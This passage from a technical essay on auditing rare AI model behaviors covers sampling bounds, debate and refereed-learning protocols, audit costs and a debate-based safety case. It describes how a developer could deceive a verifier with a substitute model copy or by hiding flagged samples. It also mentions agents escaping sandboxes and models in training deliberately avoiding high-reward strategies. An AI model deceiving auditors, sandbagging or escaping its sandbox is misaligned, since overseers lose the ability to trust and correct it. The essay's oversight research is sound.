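2. If the source is B, a lying claimant can say exactly what an honest claimant would say about A. This includes any answers about the verifier's samples.
3. The verifier's questions and the claimant's answers then follow the same rules in both cases. The only difference is whether the n samples come from A or from B.
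4. The total variation distance between A and B is p. Each sample adds at most p to the distance between the two sets of data, so n samples from A and n from B are at most np apart. The probability that the verifier accepts can therefore differ by at most np.
5. Soundness requires the verifier to accept with probability at most β if the source is B. So np must be at least 1 − α − β.

With both error rates at 5%, the verifier needs at least 0.9/p samples, whatever the claimant tells them. For a rate p of one in a million, that is 900,000 samples.

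The prover doesn't save any samples, because the verifier could play the prover's part itself, always answering as an honest prover would if the source were A. This gives a test with the same number of samples and the same error rates but no prover. So the best fixed test for p against 2p takes about 15.7/p samples with or without a prover. Chiesa and Gur used this kind of simulation for uniformity, and Herman and Rothblum extended it to conversations of any length.

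A developer could tell this lie in practice by training a second copy of the model to have a lower rate, then answering every question about that copy, with genuine logs and test results. The verifier would find nothing wrong with the answers unless their own samples exposed the lie.

The same proof covers two opposing parties, as in a debate. If the source is A, the claimant is honest and the challenger says what an honest challenger would say if the source were B. If the source is B, the challenger is honest and the claimant says what an honest claimant would say if the source were A. The verifier hears the same arguments in both cases, so a protocol that always lets the honest party win must use the samples to tell A from B, and it needs just as many of them.

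The verifier also can't avoid the limit by having the developer draw the samples and then rerunning a few as a spot check. Suppose the true rate is 2 in a million, and the developer draws 3 million outputs from random seeds that the verifier chose. About six will show the behavior, and a dishonest developer can hide it by replacing only those six. To have a 95% chance of rerunning at least one of them, the verifier would have to rerun about 1.2 million outputs.

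### Access that gets around the limit

The proof assumes that the verifier's only access to the source is through samples of finished outputs. A verifier who can see or control more of the process can directly check some of the prover's claims. Herman and Rothblum point out that if the verifier has a full description of the device that produces the samples, the number of samples is no longer an issue, and the difficulty is how much computation the verifier needs.

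If the verifier has access to token probabilities, it can check a challenger's claim about a particular text by running the model once. The challenger can also supply a proposal model for importance sampling. As in the earlier example, the verifier can then refute a falsely low claim with far fewer draws, and it doesn't have to trust the challenger to do so.

Prefix access lets the verifier split a rare event into more common steps. Suppose a model begins one answer in 1,000 with a certain sentence, and one in 1,000 of those answers turns out harmful. Then one answer in a million both begins with the sentence and is harmful. If the challenger names the sentence, the verifier can estimate each rate to within about 20% from 96,000 draws, which gives their product to within about 28%. Ordinary sampling would need about 48 million outputs to be as precise.

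If the dispute is about real use, the challenger can name a prompt that they say triggers the behavior. If the prompt does so one time in ten, thirty runs will confirm that it sometimes triggers the behavior, but the verifier still has to find out how often users send that prompt.

In all of these cases, the prover helps by pointing to something the verifier can check. As with proposal models, this works better for a challenger who says the rate is high than for a claimant who says it is low, because the claimant may leave out a route to the output.

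## Let two opposing parties narrow the dispute before sampling

After hearing both the claimant and the challenger, the verifier knows where they disagree and can concentrate its samples there. Arguments can't reduce the number of finished outputs that a rare-event claim requires, but the parties can save work by showing which outputs are worth counting and which labels need checking. If the verifier has prefix access, they can also reduce a dispute about whole outputs to a dispute about one step.

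### Counting only the outputs that separate two descriptions

In the simplest case, each party states a full output distribution, usually by handing over a model. Suppose a company says it serves a developer's published weights, and a challenger says the company serves a particular 8-bit copy of them. The verifier has both models and can compute the probability each gives to any text. Let P be the distribution the company states and Q the one the challenger states.

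The Scheffé test, named after the statistician Henry Scheffé, looks only at whether a text belongs to the set

A = {x : P(x) > Q(x)}.

No set of texts has a larger difference in probability between P and Q than A, so P(A) − Q(A) is the total variation distance between the two models. The verifier estimates P(A) and Q(A) by sampling the stated models P and Q, then samples texts from the service and measures the share that falls in A. The party whose model's estimated probability for A is closer to that share wins.

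This is a test of a single yes-or-no rate, as *A Distribution Testing Approach to Clustering Distributions* (2025) explains, and the gap between the two possible rates is the total variation distance. The verifier errs only if the measured share is off by at least half the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5% errors therefore require

n = 2 × ln(20) / TV² ≈ 6 / TV².

If the distance is 0.5, 24 sampled texts are enough, however many texts are possible. Identity tests need around √N samples because the verifier must detect every kind of departure from P, whereas here Q is the only alternative.

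The verifier needs only one probability from the service, so the test can also work with private data. *Sample-Optimal Locally Private Hypothesis Selection and the Provable Benefits of Interactivity* (2023) covers the case where each person reveals only a deliberately noisy answer about their own sample.

The test saves nothing if the parties disagree only about the rate of one rare behavior. The set A then just separates outputs with the behavior from outputs without it, so the verifier still has to count cases.

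The Scheffé test can waste samples. Suppose the claimant says that a model gives 50% short answers, 50% long answers and no harmful ones, while the challenger's figures are 50.1%, 48.9% and 1%. The challenger gives more probability to both short and harmful answers, so the test combines them and compares 50% with 51.1%. This takes about 22,000 samples, whereas counting only the harmful answers would take about 300.

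A likelihood-ratio test would give the harmful answers their proper weight, but it can fail badly if neither description is exact. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* illustrates this with stated rates of zero and one half. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. At least one case will almost certainly appear in 5,000 samples. Because the claimant gave it a probability of zero, the likelihood ratio favors the challenger, whose rate is 500 times too high. The claimant wins the Scheffé test, because about 99.9% of the outputs fall on the claimant's side. The claimant's description is indeed closer, though a single case also refutes a claim of "never".

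### Choosing between two wrong descriptions

If the better of the two descriptions is a distance η from the truth, the true share of outputs in A differs from that description's figure by at most η. If η is no more than a quarter of the distance between P and Q, the verifier still has half of its original margin for sampling error and needs about 24/TV² samples instead of 6/TV². *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* uses the same margin to show that the test tolerates contaminated data.

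If η is larger, the verifier may choose the worse description even with unlimited samples, but only if P and Q are at most 2η apart. The winner is therefore at most η + 2η = 3η from the truth. *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the same factor of three for any number of candidate descriptions, with a small allowance for sampling error. It also proves that a verifier who must pick one of the candidates can't guarantee a smaller factor unless the number of samples grows with the number of possible outcomes.

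The verifier doesn't learn η, though, because estimating how far a given description is from the truth takes around N/log N samples, which is infeasible for text. The winner may therefore be a poor description that beat a worse one.

A claim may also win for irrelevant reasons. A claimant who describes a model's style correctly but understates its rate of harmful outputs tenfold will beat a challenger who has the right rate but the wrong style. To prevent this, the parties can agree on one model for the harmless outputs and disagree only about the harmful ones. If harmful outputs are rare, the verifier still needs as many samples as before.

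### Letting the parties label the outputs

Opposing parties can reduce the number of labels needed by much more. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, study a verifier with two competing provers, at least one of them honest. In one of their protocols, the verifier draws the samples and sends them to both provers, who report a value for each. If the provers disagree anywhere, the verifier checks one disputed value and then uses all the values from whichever prover was right.

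In the earlier example of a grader that flags about 1,000 harmless outputs in a million, checking its labels properly would take one person years. If both parties label the million outputs and one of them makes no mistakes, a single human judgment can replace this work.

Real parties make honest mistakes, so the verifier should check every disagreement. This still takes far less reading, because the challenger has a reason to search for cases the claimant missed, and the claimant has a reason to contest false accusations. The verifier will miss a case only if both parties miss it or the person who settles the disagreement is wrong.

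Narrowing the dispute doesn't reduce the number of outputs the judge needs to sample. Canetti and colleagues prove that, even with two provers, a verifier who can only draw random labeled examples needs at least on the order of 1/η of them to choose the better of two models within an error of η.

### Checking one step of a long computation

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides. They wanted to supervise work too long or difficult for a person to check directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs very little.

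In such a debate, the parties argue about a long computation that consults an oracle, a source they can query but not look inside, such as human judgment. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the claimant writes out every step, the challenger points to one that is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

The verifier also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) represents the computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The claimant writes down the value at every gate, and the challenger names a faulty one. The verifier reads that gate's address, its two inputs and its output, which total log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. If two parties agree on 3 million labels but not on how many are "harmful", the verifier can settle the count by reading about 30 bits, though someone still has to produce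 the outputs and labels. Letting the verifier make random choices reduces the reading only modestly.

Human judgments vary, so the 2023 paper also gives a protocol for a stochastic oracle, which may answer the same question differently each time. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out badly flawed studies. It might claim that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in one study. If the opposing system disputes this, the verifier asks a group of raters about that study alone.

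In general, the computation has T steps, each of which writes one bit. The claimant says that the last bit, the computation's output, is 1 with probability at least 2/3.

1. The claimant states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that matter for this step.
2. Each party picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
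3. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. The challenger can stop the debate if the claimant has stated a wrong probability. If the challenger doesn't, the parties go on to the next bit.
5. If the challenger stops the debate, the verifier samples that one step r times. The verifier rejects the claim if the share of ones differs from the stated probability by at least 1/(4d), and accepts it otherwise.
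6. If the debate reaches the end, the verifier accepts the claim if the last bit is 1.

The shared random number prevents the claimant from stating correct probabilities and then picking whichever bits help its case. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as at least one party picks its own number honestly and neither sees the other's number first. To keep the numbers secret, each party gets the other's number from a separate copy of the opposing model.

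### How small errors add up

The verifier accepts a stated probability that is slightly wrong, and small errors over thousands of steps could reverse the final answer. The protocol therefore works only for computations that don't magnify such errors too much. A computation is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for any other oracle O′,

|Pr[output is 1 with O] − Pr[output is 1 with O′]| < K × (largest difference in their answer probabilities).

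If a computation passes on one judgment, K is about 1. If it outputs 1 only when 100 separate judgments are all "yes", and each is nearly certain, K is about 100. If it takes a majority vote of 101 judgments, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", K is about 8, because errors in individual votes have less effect. For a computation with T steps, K can be as large as a constant multiple of T.

The paper's Theorem 6.2 covers K-Lipschitz computations that output 1 with probability above 2/3 if the answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no. If the answer is yes, an honest claimant wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the challenger does. If the answer is no, an honest challenger limits the claimant's chance of winning to at most 2/5. The number of oracle queries the verifier makes grows with K² but not with the number of steps.

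The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, so undetected errors can shift the final probability by at most K/d = 1/150. The rest of the allowance covers sampling mistakes. For a false claim, the proof adds everything up as

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

With winning chances of 60% and 40%, one debate doesn't prove much. The verifier would have to repeat it about 65 times and take the majority verdict to bring both error rates down to 5%.

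### What a constant number of samples costs

In the printed protocol, the verifier checks a disputed step with r = 192d² × ln(100) samples. At K = 1, d is 150, so

r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 20 million.

This number doesn't depend on how many steps the computation has, but it is too large to be practical if the oracle is a panel of people. At K = 8, it rises to 1.3 billion.

The sample count is high partly because the proof uses a loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same accuracy with 32d² × ln(100) samples, or about 3.3 million. The authors also checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, as *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes. The Lean version uses different constants and takes its random numbers from outside the debate. In the paper, the authors advise readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt, so 20 million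 is the number of samples the printed protocol uses rather than a proven minimum.

Rare events cause a more serious problem. At K = 1, the verifier tolerates errors of up to 1/(4d) = 1/600. Suppose the true probability at one step is 1 in 10,000 and the claimant states zero. If the challenger objects, the event will occur about 2,000 times in 20 million samples, and the verifier will still accept the claimant's figure. This error is harmless if the final probability is near 2/3 or 1/3, but would be disastrous in a dispute about a rate of one in a million.

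The parties could try to avoid this by debating the result of an entire sampling test. To distinguish rates of 1 and 10 per million, the computation would draw 630,000 outputs and return 1 if at most two showed the behavior. But changing the model's rate by a few millionths can reverse that result, so K is above 100,000. The printed formula would then require more than 10¹⁷ samples to check a single draw, while running the test takes only 630,000.

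### A one-in-a-million claim in six steps

Checking one step is still useful for rare events if the verifier chooses a tolerance that suits them. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from the debate papers.

Suppose a model shows the target behavior only by writing six particular passages in order. The claimant says each passage follows the earlier ones with probability 0.1, so the overall rate would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The true rate is one in 100,000.

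The true probabilities of the six steps must multiply to ten times the claimed product. If every step were off by a factor of less than 10^(1/6) ≈ 1.47, the product would be off by a factor of less than ten. So at least one step must have a true probability of 0.147 or more.

The challenger names that step, say the fourth. The verifier fixes the first three passages, samples the next passage 530 times and counts how often the fourth passage appears. The expected count is 53 if the claimant is right and at least 78 if the challenger is. If the verifier rejects the claim at a count of 65 or more, both error rates are about 5%. Testing the overall rate directly would take about 630,000 complete outputs.

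Like multilevel splitting, this method needs fewer samples because it replaces one rare event with several common ones. The table shows how many samples a disputed step takes if the claimant divides the same one-in-a-million claim into equal steps.

| Claimed chain | Some step must be off by at least | Samples to test that step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step of one in a million | 10 times | 630,000 |
| 2 steps of one in 1,000 | 3.2 times | 4,600 |
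| 6 steps of 0.1 | 1.47 times | 530 |
| 20 steps of 0.5 | 1.12 times | 720 |

These are the hardest cases, with the error spread evenly over all six steps. If the whole error were in one step, that passage would follow every time instead of one time in ten, and a few samples would reveal the error.

The challenger has to know which step to name. With six steps, the verifier could manage without this help by testing all six with a few thousand samples. The challenger matters more if there are thousands of steps. The verifier does need prefix access, because if it could only draw whole outputs, it would almost never see the first three passages together.

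The illustration also assumes that the model can produce the behavior only through the six passages. If there is another way, the claimant can leave it out and state all six probabilities correctly. The verifier will then find no faulty step, even though the claimed overall rate is too low.

### Dividing the total among all routes

To cover every route, the parties have to argue about the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all texts, where h(x) is the grader's label. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol for disputed sums, called certifiable sum. The claimant states the total and divides it between two halves of the possible texts, for instance according to the first token. If the total is wrong, the amount for at least one half must be wrong too. The challenger picks that half, the claimant divides its amount again, and so on until a single text remains. The verifier computes that text's probability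 and has the grader label it. The parties then swap roles to test the challenger's total in the same way.

For texts of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each side would need about 1,700 halvings. The verifier would check only two texts in all and wouldn't have to sample any outputs, even for a rate of one in a billion. The 1/p limit for opaque sources doesn't apply here because the verifier can read token probabilities.

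An honest party must know the exact total probability of each half, but each half contains far too many texts to add up. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, some tasks in their general setting require exponential work from the provers, even if everyone has the models' full descriptions. Rounding is also a problem, because an honest party whose software computes slightly different probabilities could lose to an opponent who points out the discrepancy.

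A challenger may also know that a total is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. It might have found ten cases in a million outputs of its own, enough to refute the claimed total. But after a few halvings, hardly any of those cases remain to help locate the error.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate researchers call the general form of this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. Both parties can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest claimant can still argue that it is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. The challenger knows that this is false for some range but can't tell which one.

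In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the claimant breaks a claim into subclaims, and the challenger estimates the probability that each one is true instead of finding the flaw. The claimant then picks one subclaim and says whether the challenger's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgment settles the last one. In each round, the claimant gains or loses points in proportion to the error in the challenger's probability.

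If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the challenger gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The claimant will probably pick a true one, for which the challenger's estimate is off by only 1/q, so the claimant gains little by hiding the flaw. The challenger can always find good enough estimates, but the computation required grows in proportion to 2^(3q), a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

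An honest claimant can win only if its argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if these errors change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The 2026 version corrects both.

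A claimant with a correct claim still loses if all the arguments for it are unstable. When the claim is that a model is harmless, this error is safer than accepting a false claim, but a developer with a safe model might be unable to prove that it is safe.

### How much one mistake can change

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. The claimant breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the challenger then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, the claimant loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

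Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it, and the claimant says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the claimant wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If the challenger picks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random, the chance of picking one that was wrongly counted is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, even if the challenger doesn't know in advance which papers those are.

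Now suppose the claimant says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One wrong paper could reverse the majority, so the challenger might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, the challenger only has to show that a single error could change the result.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ in prover-estimator debate. It is 4 if two thirds of the papers support the claim and 50 if 50 of 99 do. It reaches its worst possible value, q, for an argument in which all q subclaims must be true.

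If a debate has d rounds, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, it exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give at least a 95% chance of exposing the false claim. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the parties can only query human judgment and not inspect how it works. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgments to be right 95% of the time, or 58 in this example. Their guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they apply to each question instead of on average, and because honesty is the best strategy whatever the other party does.

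### One prover instead of two

Debate needs two capable parties, at least one of them honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may be unrealistic, because the two AI systems may differ in ability and neither may have enough reason to tell the truth. In July 2026 they published proofs that need only one untrusted prover.

Their main method requires a robust computation, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The prover commits to all the questions and answers, and the verifier checks around 1/ε of them with the oracle. The verifier will probably find a false answer if there are many, and a few false answers don't affect the output. The prover must also show that it worked out the questions correctly, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Another of their methods needs just one query, but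 it only works if the oracle has the algebraic structure of a low-degree polynomial, which human judgment doesn't obviously have.

Chen and colleagues' proofs assume a deterministic oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same question. Prover-estimator debate, the sensitivity-based protocol and the result about reading 30 bits also assume this. Of these methods, only the 2023 protocol allows the oracle's answers to vary.

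A verifier can make a language model's output repeatable by including the random seed in the question. The question "Does the output from seed 4,217 show the behavior?" has one answer, as long as everyone runs the same software in the same way. If human graders disagree about that output, the parties also need a fixed rule for deciding its label, such as a recorded vote.

### Why rare-event claims are fragile

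Suppose a claimant says a behavior occurs in at most one in a million outputs, and supports this with 630,000 outputs from fixed seeds, all labeled harmless. The claim fails if three or more of them show the behavior, so three wrong labels would reverse the conclusion, and ρ is 630,000/3 = 210,000. If exactly three labels are wrong, a challenger who picks outputs at random needs about 630,000 picks for a 95% chance of finding one. The single-prover method would need around 210,000 judgments, because a few wrong labels per million can reverse the result.

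A larger sample hardly helps. If one party claims 1 case per million and the other claims 10, changing 9 labels per million is enough to turn one party's result into the other's, so ρ stays above 100,000 however many outputs the claimant presents.

A challenger who can grade every output avoids this problem by pointing out the wrong labels. Stability matters when neither party can be sure of the labels, for example if the question is whether a set of instructions would produce a working weapon.

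Breaking the rare event into common steps makes the argument much more stable. In the six-step illustration, suppose 53 of the 530 samples at one step continue with the next passage. Reversing the result for that step would require 12 of the other 477 labels to be wrong, so ρ is only about 40.

The weak point is the claim that the model has no other route to the behavior. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, warns that most practical computations include at least one unstable point, where a single mistake could ruin the result. To support the single-route claim, the claimant would have to show that every other way of starting an answer leads to the behavior too rarely to matter. One exception could make the stated rate wrong, and the challenger may not know where to look for it.

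## Fit the check to what an audit can afford

When the parties can't break a rare behavior into steps, the verifier has to go back to sampling whole outputs and needs about 3/p of them to rule out a rate of p. Whether an audit can afford that depends mostly on the price of one output.

### What 3/p outputs cost

For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens a customer sends and $40 for every million the model writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A 200-token question with a 150-token answer costs about 0.8 cents. The grader can be a cheaper model, such as Anthropic's Opus, which costs half as much (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). Grading adds about 0.2 cents, which brings the total to about one cent. If the model reasons for 1,000 tokens before answering, the total is about five cents.

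For an agent, $5 buys 75,000 tokens of output, 200,000 tokens of new input and 2 million tokens of earlier input reread at a discount. In the table below, human review costs $2 per output, assuming two minutes each at $60 an hour.

| Rate to rule out | Outputs needed | Short graded answers | Agent runs | Human-reviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3 | $1,500 | $600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
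| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $3,000 | $1.5 million | $600,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 | $15 million | $6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $300,000 | $150 million | $60 million |

The figures in the last two columns could easily be much higher. A weapons expert who charges $200 an hour and needs half an hour per answer would make human review 50 times as expensive. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) quotes a cost of $26.54 per task from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At that price, 3 million agent runs would cost about $80 million.

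Agent runs also take time. A run that writes 75,000 tokens takes 13 minutes at the 98 tokens per second that TrustList gives for Fable 5.2. Three million such runs would take 73 years one after another, or 27 days with 1,000 running at once.

### What published evaluations could have ruled out

Most published tests of agents are far too small to measure rare behavior. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. With one run per task, a behavior that never appeared could still occur in up to about 1 in 13 runs.

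The table below shows the same calculation for other evaluations, as if each had found no cases and its samples were independent. The last column uses this section's prices of one cent per answer and $5 per agent run, not what the evaluators spent.

| Evaluation | Samples | Lowest rate ruled out | Cost at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 38 | 1 in 13 | $190 |
| The UK institute's cybersecurity exercise | 43 | 1 in 14 | $215 |
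| Anthropic's Siren scenarios | About 1,700 | 1 in 570 | $8,500 |
| Angell and colleagues, for each prompt | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | $100 |
| OpenAI's test set in the Times case | 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 | $680 |
| Anthropic's first search for break-ins | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 | $705,000 |

METR wanted to know what Mythos 5 could do, and 38 tasks may be enough for that, because a single success shows that a model has an ability. Checking a claim that the model almost never does something it can do takes many more runs.

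### The same arithmetic for driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem a decade ago. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and the company would have replaced the software under test long before then.

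Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Human drivers have about 175 reported crashes for every death, so roughly a million miles would be enough, Bishop (2016) wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list. A hundred cars could together drive that far in a year. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and they work the same way whoever is driving. Thomas (2016) replied in the same discussion that the cars would have to encounter the same range of conditions as human drivers, and equally often.

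Later practice relied largely on such comparisons, along with simulated driving and gradual expansion from city to city. In 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo reported fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That distance was still too short to test the death rate directly, because human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over it at the rate in the RAND report.

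A verifier of language models can also count a more common step toward the harm, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. But nobody knows what share of these escapes would lead to serious harm, or whether that share is stable. A more capable model might escape less often but do more damage each time.

### How losses set the tolerable rate

How rare a behavior needs to be depends on how much harm each case does and how often people use the model. If money can make up for the harm, then

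tolerable rate = tolerated loss per year / (uses per year × loss per case).

Suppose people use a model a million times a day, and the verifier tolerates losses of $1 million a year.

| Loss per case | Tolerable rate | Outputs needed to rule out a higher rate | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 36,500 | 110,000 | $1,100 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 3.65 million | 11 million | $110,000 |
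| $1 million | 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | $11 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 36.5 billion | 110 billion | $1.1 billion |

The test needs 3L/T times as many outputs as the model's users draw in a year, where L is the loss per case and T is the yearly loss the verifier tolerates. So if a single case costs more than a third of the tolerated yearly loss, the test needs more than a year's worth of outputs. If each case costs $100 million and the verifier tolerates $1 million a year, it needs 300 years' worth.

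For a harm that nobody can undo, the verifier can limit the chance that it ever happens, since a yearly average makes no sense. Keeping that chance below 1 in 1,000 over a billion uses requires a rate below 1 in a trillion. Testing this would take 3 trillion outputs, or $30 billion at one cent each.

The harm from each kind of error also determines how sure the verifier should be. If clearing a bad model is 99 times as harmful as failing a good one, the verifier should clear a model only if the chance that it is bad is below 1%. That chance depends on both the test result and what the verifier knew beforehand.

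### A safety case for low stakes

Some safety arguments avoid the problem by relying on limits to what a single mistake can do. UK AISI's alignment team has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) for an AI research agent trained through debate. The argument is meant to show that the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε of cases, and it depends on a separate claim that mistakes at this rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome.

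That second claim depends on the setting. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. Training continues during use to keep the error rate from rising. In the sketch, this setting counts as low-stakes because a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the agent makes 20,000 decisions before its next round of training, about 20 of them could be bad. That may be acceptable if serious damage would take hundreds of bad decisions, but not if one is enough.

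The sketch adds a check for the finished paper. A copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps only if the checker can catch a flaw in one debate that it missed in another.

UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet. Among other gaps, nobody knows how to guarantee that a model in training isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn it a high reward.

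### Spending a fixed budget

If a verifier with a fixed budget can test for the tolerable rate, the order of the checks greatly affects how much work the audit takes. The verifier can proceed as follows.

1. Work out the tolerable rate and the cost of testing it. If the cost is over budget, tell the parties before spending anything.
2. Run a cheap screen over all kinds of prompts, including some that each party suggests. This catches high rates early and shows how often the grader raises false flags.
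3. Run a sequential test on the prompts where the parties' predictions differ most.
4. If the parties provide token probabilities and a proposal model, use importance sampling for the prompts where cases are still too rare to count.
5. Have people review every flag before it counts as a case, and set aside money for this at the start.

Reviewing the grader's false flags can cost more than the samples. If two people review each flag and each is paid $2, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 adds an average of 0.4 cents per output. A rate of 1 in 100 adds 4 cents, which is four times the price of a short answer.

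Anthropic's wider search for break-ins shows how much money a cheap first scan can save. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, having Opus read all 481 million transcripts would have cost about $19 million at list prices. Reading only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged would have cost about $370,000. However, Claude never reviewed the cases the first scan missed.

### One audit from start to finish

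The numbers in this example are invented. An insurance company's chatbot sometimes tells customers that their policy covers a loss when it doesn't. The chatbot's developer claims this happens in at most 1 in 100,000 answers. A consumer group says it happens in at least 1 in 1,000.

The verifier is a regulator with $3,000 to spend. The chatbot gives a million answers a year, each mistake costs a customer $1,000 on average, and the regulator tolerates total losses of $100,000 a year. The chatbot can therefore make at most 100 mistakes a year, or 1 in 10,000 answers, a rate that lies between the two claims.

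The regulator starts with the consumer group's evidence. The group asked the chatbot 20,000 questions from its members, and its grader flagged 38 answers. Two people read all 38 for $152 and confirm 20 mistakes, exactly 1 in 1,000. The group's members may not ask typical questions, so the rate for all customers could differ. But 18 of the 20 mistakes are about flood damage, which shows the regulator where to look.

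Flood questions make up 2% of the chatbot's traffic. If nearly all the mistakes are in flood answers, the consumer group's claim implies that about 1 in 20 of those answers is wrong, and the developer's claim implies at most 1 in 2,000. The regulator picks flood questions at random from the insurer's logs, reruns them on the same version of the chatbot and has two people read each answer. With 5% errors, the sequential test has three possible results.

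- If the first 58 answers are all correct, the regulator rejects the group's explanation, at a cost of about $230.
- If a mistake turns up in the first 33 answers, the regulator rejects the developer's claim.
- If the first mistake comes later than that, the test continues.

A mistake in the first 33 answers doesn't show that the chatbot is over the limit. If more than 1 in 200 flood answers were wrong, those mistakes alone would put it over. So the regulator draws 1,000 flood answers. It would expect 5 mistakes at that rate and 50 at the rate the group claims. If people confirm ten or more mistakes, the chatbot is over the limit and the audit can stop. This costs a little over $200 even if the group is right.

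In any other case, the regulator still has to check the rest of the traffic. It draws 70,000 answers to random questions of every kind and has two people read each answer the grader flags. If the grader catches 90% of real mistakes, the regulator can expect to confirm 0.63 mistakes at the developer's rate, 6.3 at the limit and 63 at the group's rate. The answers cost $700, and reading about 70 false flags costs another $280.

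| Confirmed mistakes in 70,000 answers | What the regulator can conclude |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The rate is below the limit. The developer's claim may be true. |
| 3 to 11 | The developer's claim is false. The rate may be above or below the limit. |
| 12 to 49 | The rate is above the limit, but the consumer group's figure is too high. |
| 50 or more | The rate is above the limit, and the consumer group may be right. |

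The regulator should fail the chatbot if it makes 3 to 11 mistakes and the developer has the burden of proof. The developer faces two tests, so if its claim is true, its chance of losing is at most about 8%.

Passing doesn't prove the developer's claim either. If the true rate were 1 in 30,000, the chatbot would pass about 65% of the time, even though the claim would be wrong by a factor of three. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take 333,000 answers with no confirmed mistakes and cost about $4,700, which is over budget. A chatbot that made mistakes at exactly the claimed rate would also fail that test 95% of the time. The regulator doesn't need that test, because the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the regulator can check it with the audit for about $1,400.

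If the dispute were about an agent that cost $5 a run, the 70,000 samples would cost $350,000. The flood test would still need only 58 runs, or $290 plus the cost of reading them. If importance sampling saved as much as it did for Angell and colleagues, it would cut the $350,000 to between $17,500 and $35,000, but it is least reliable for long transcripts like an agent's.

### What evaluators rely on when sampling can't help
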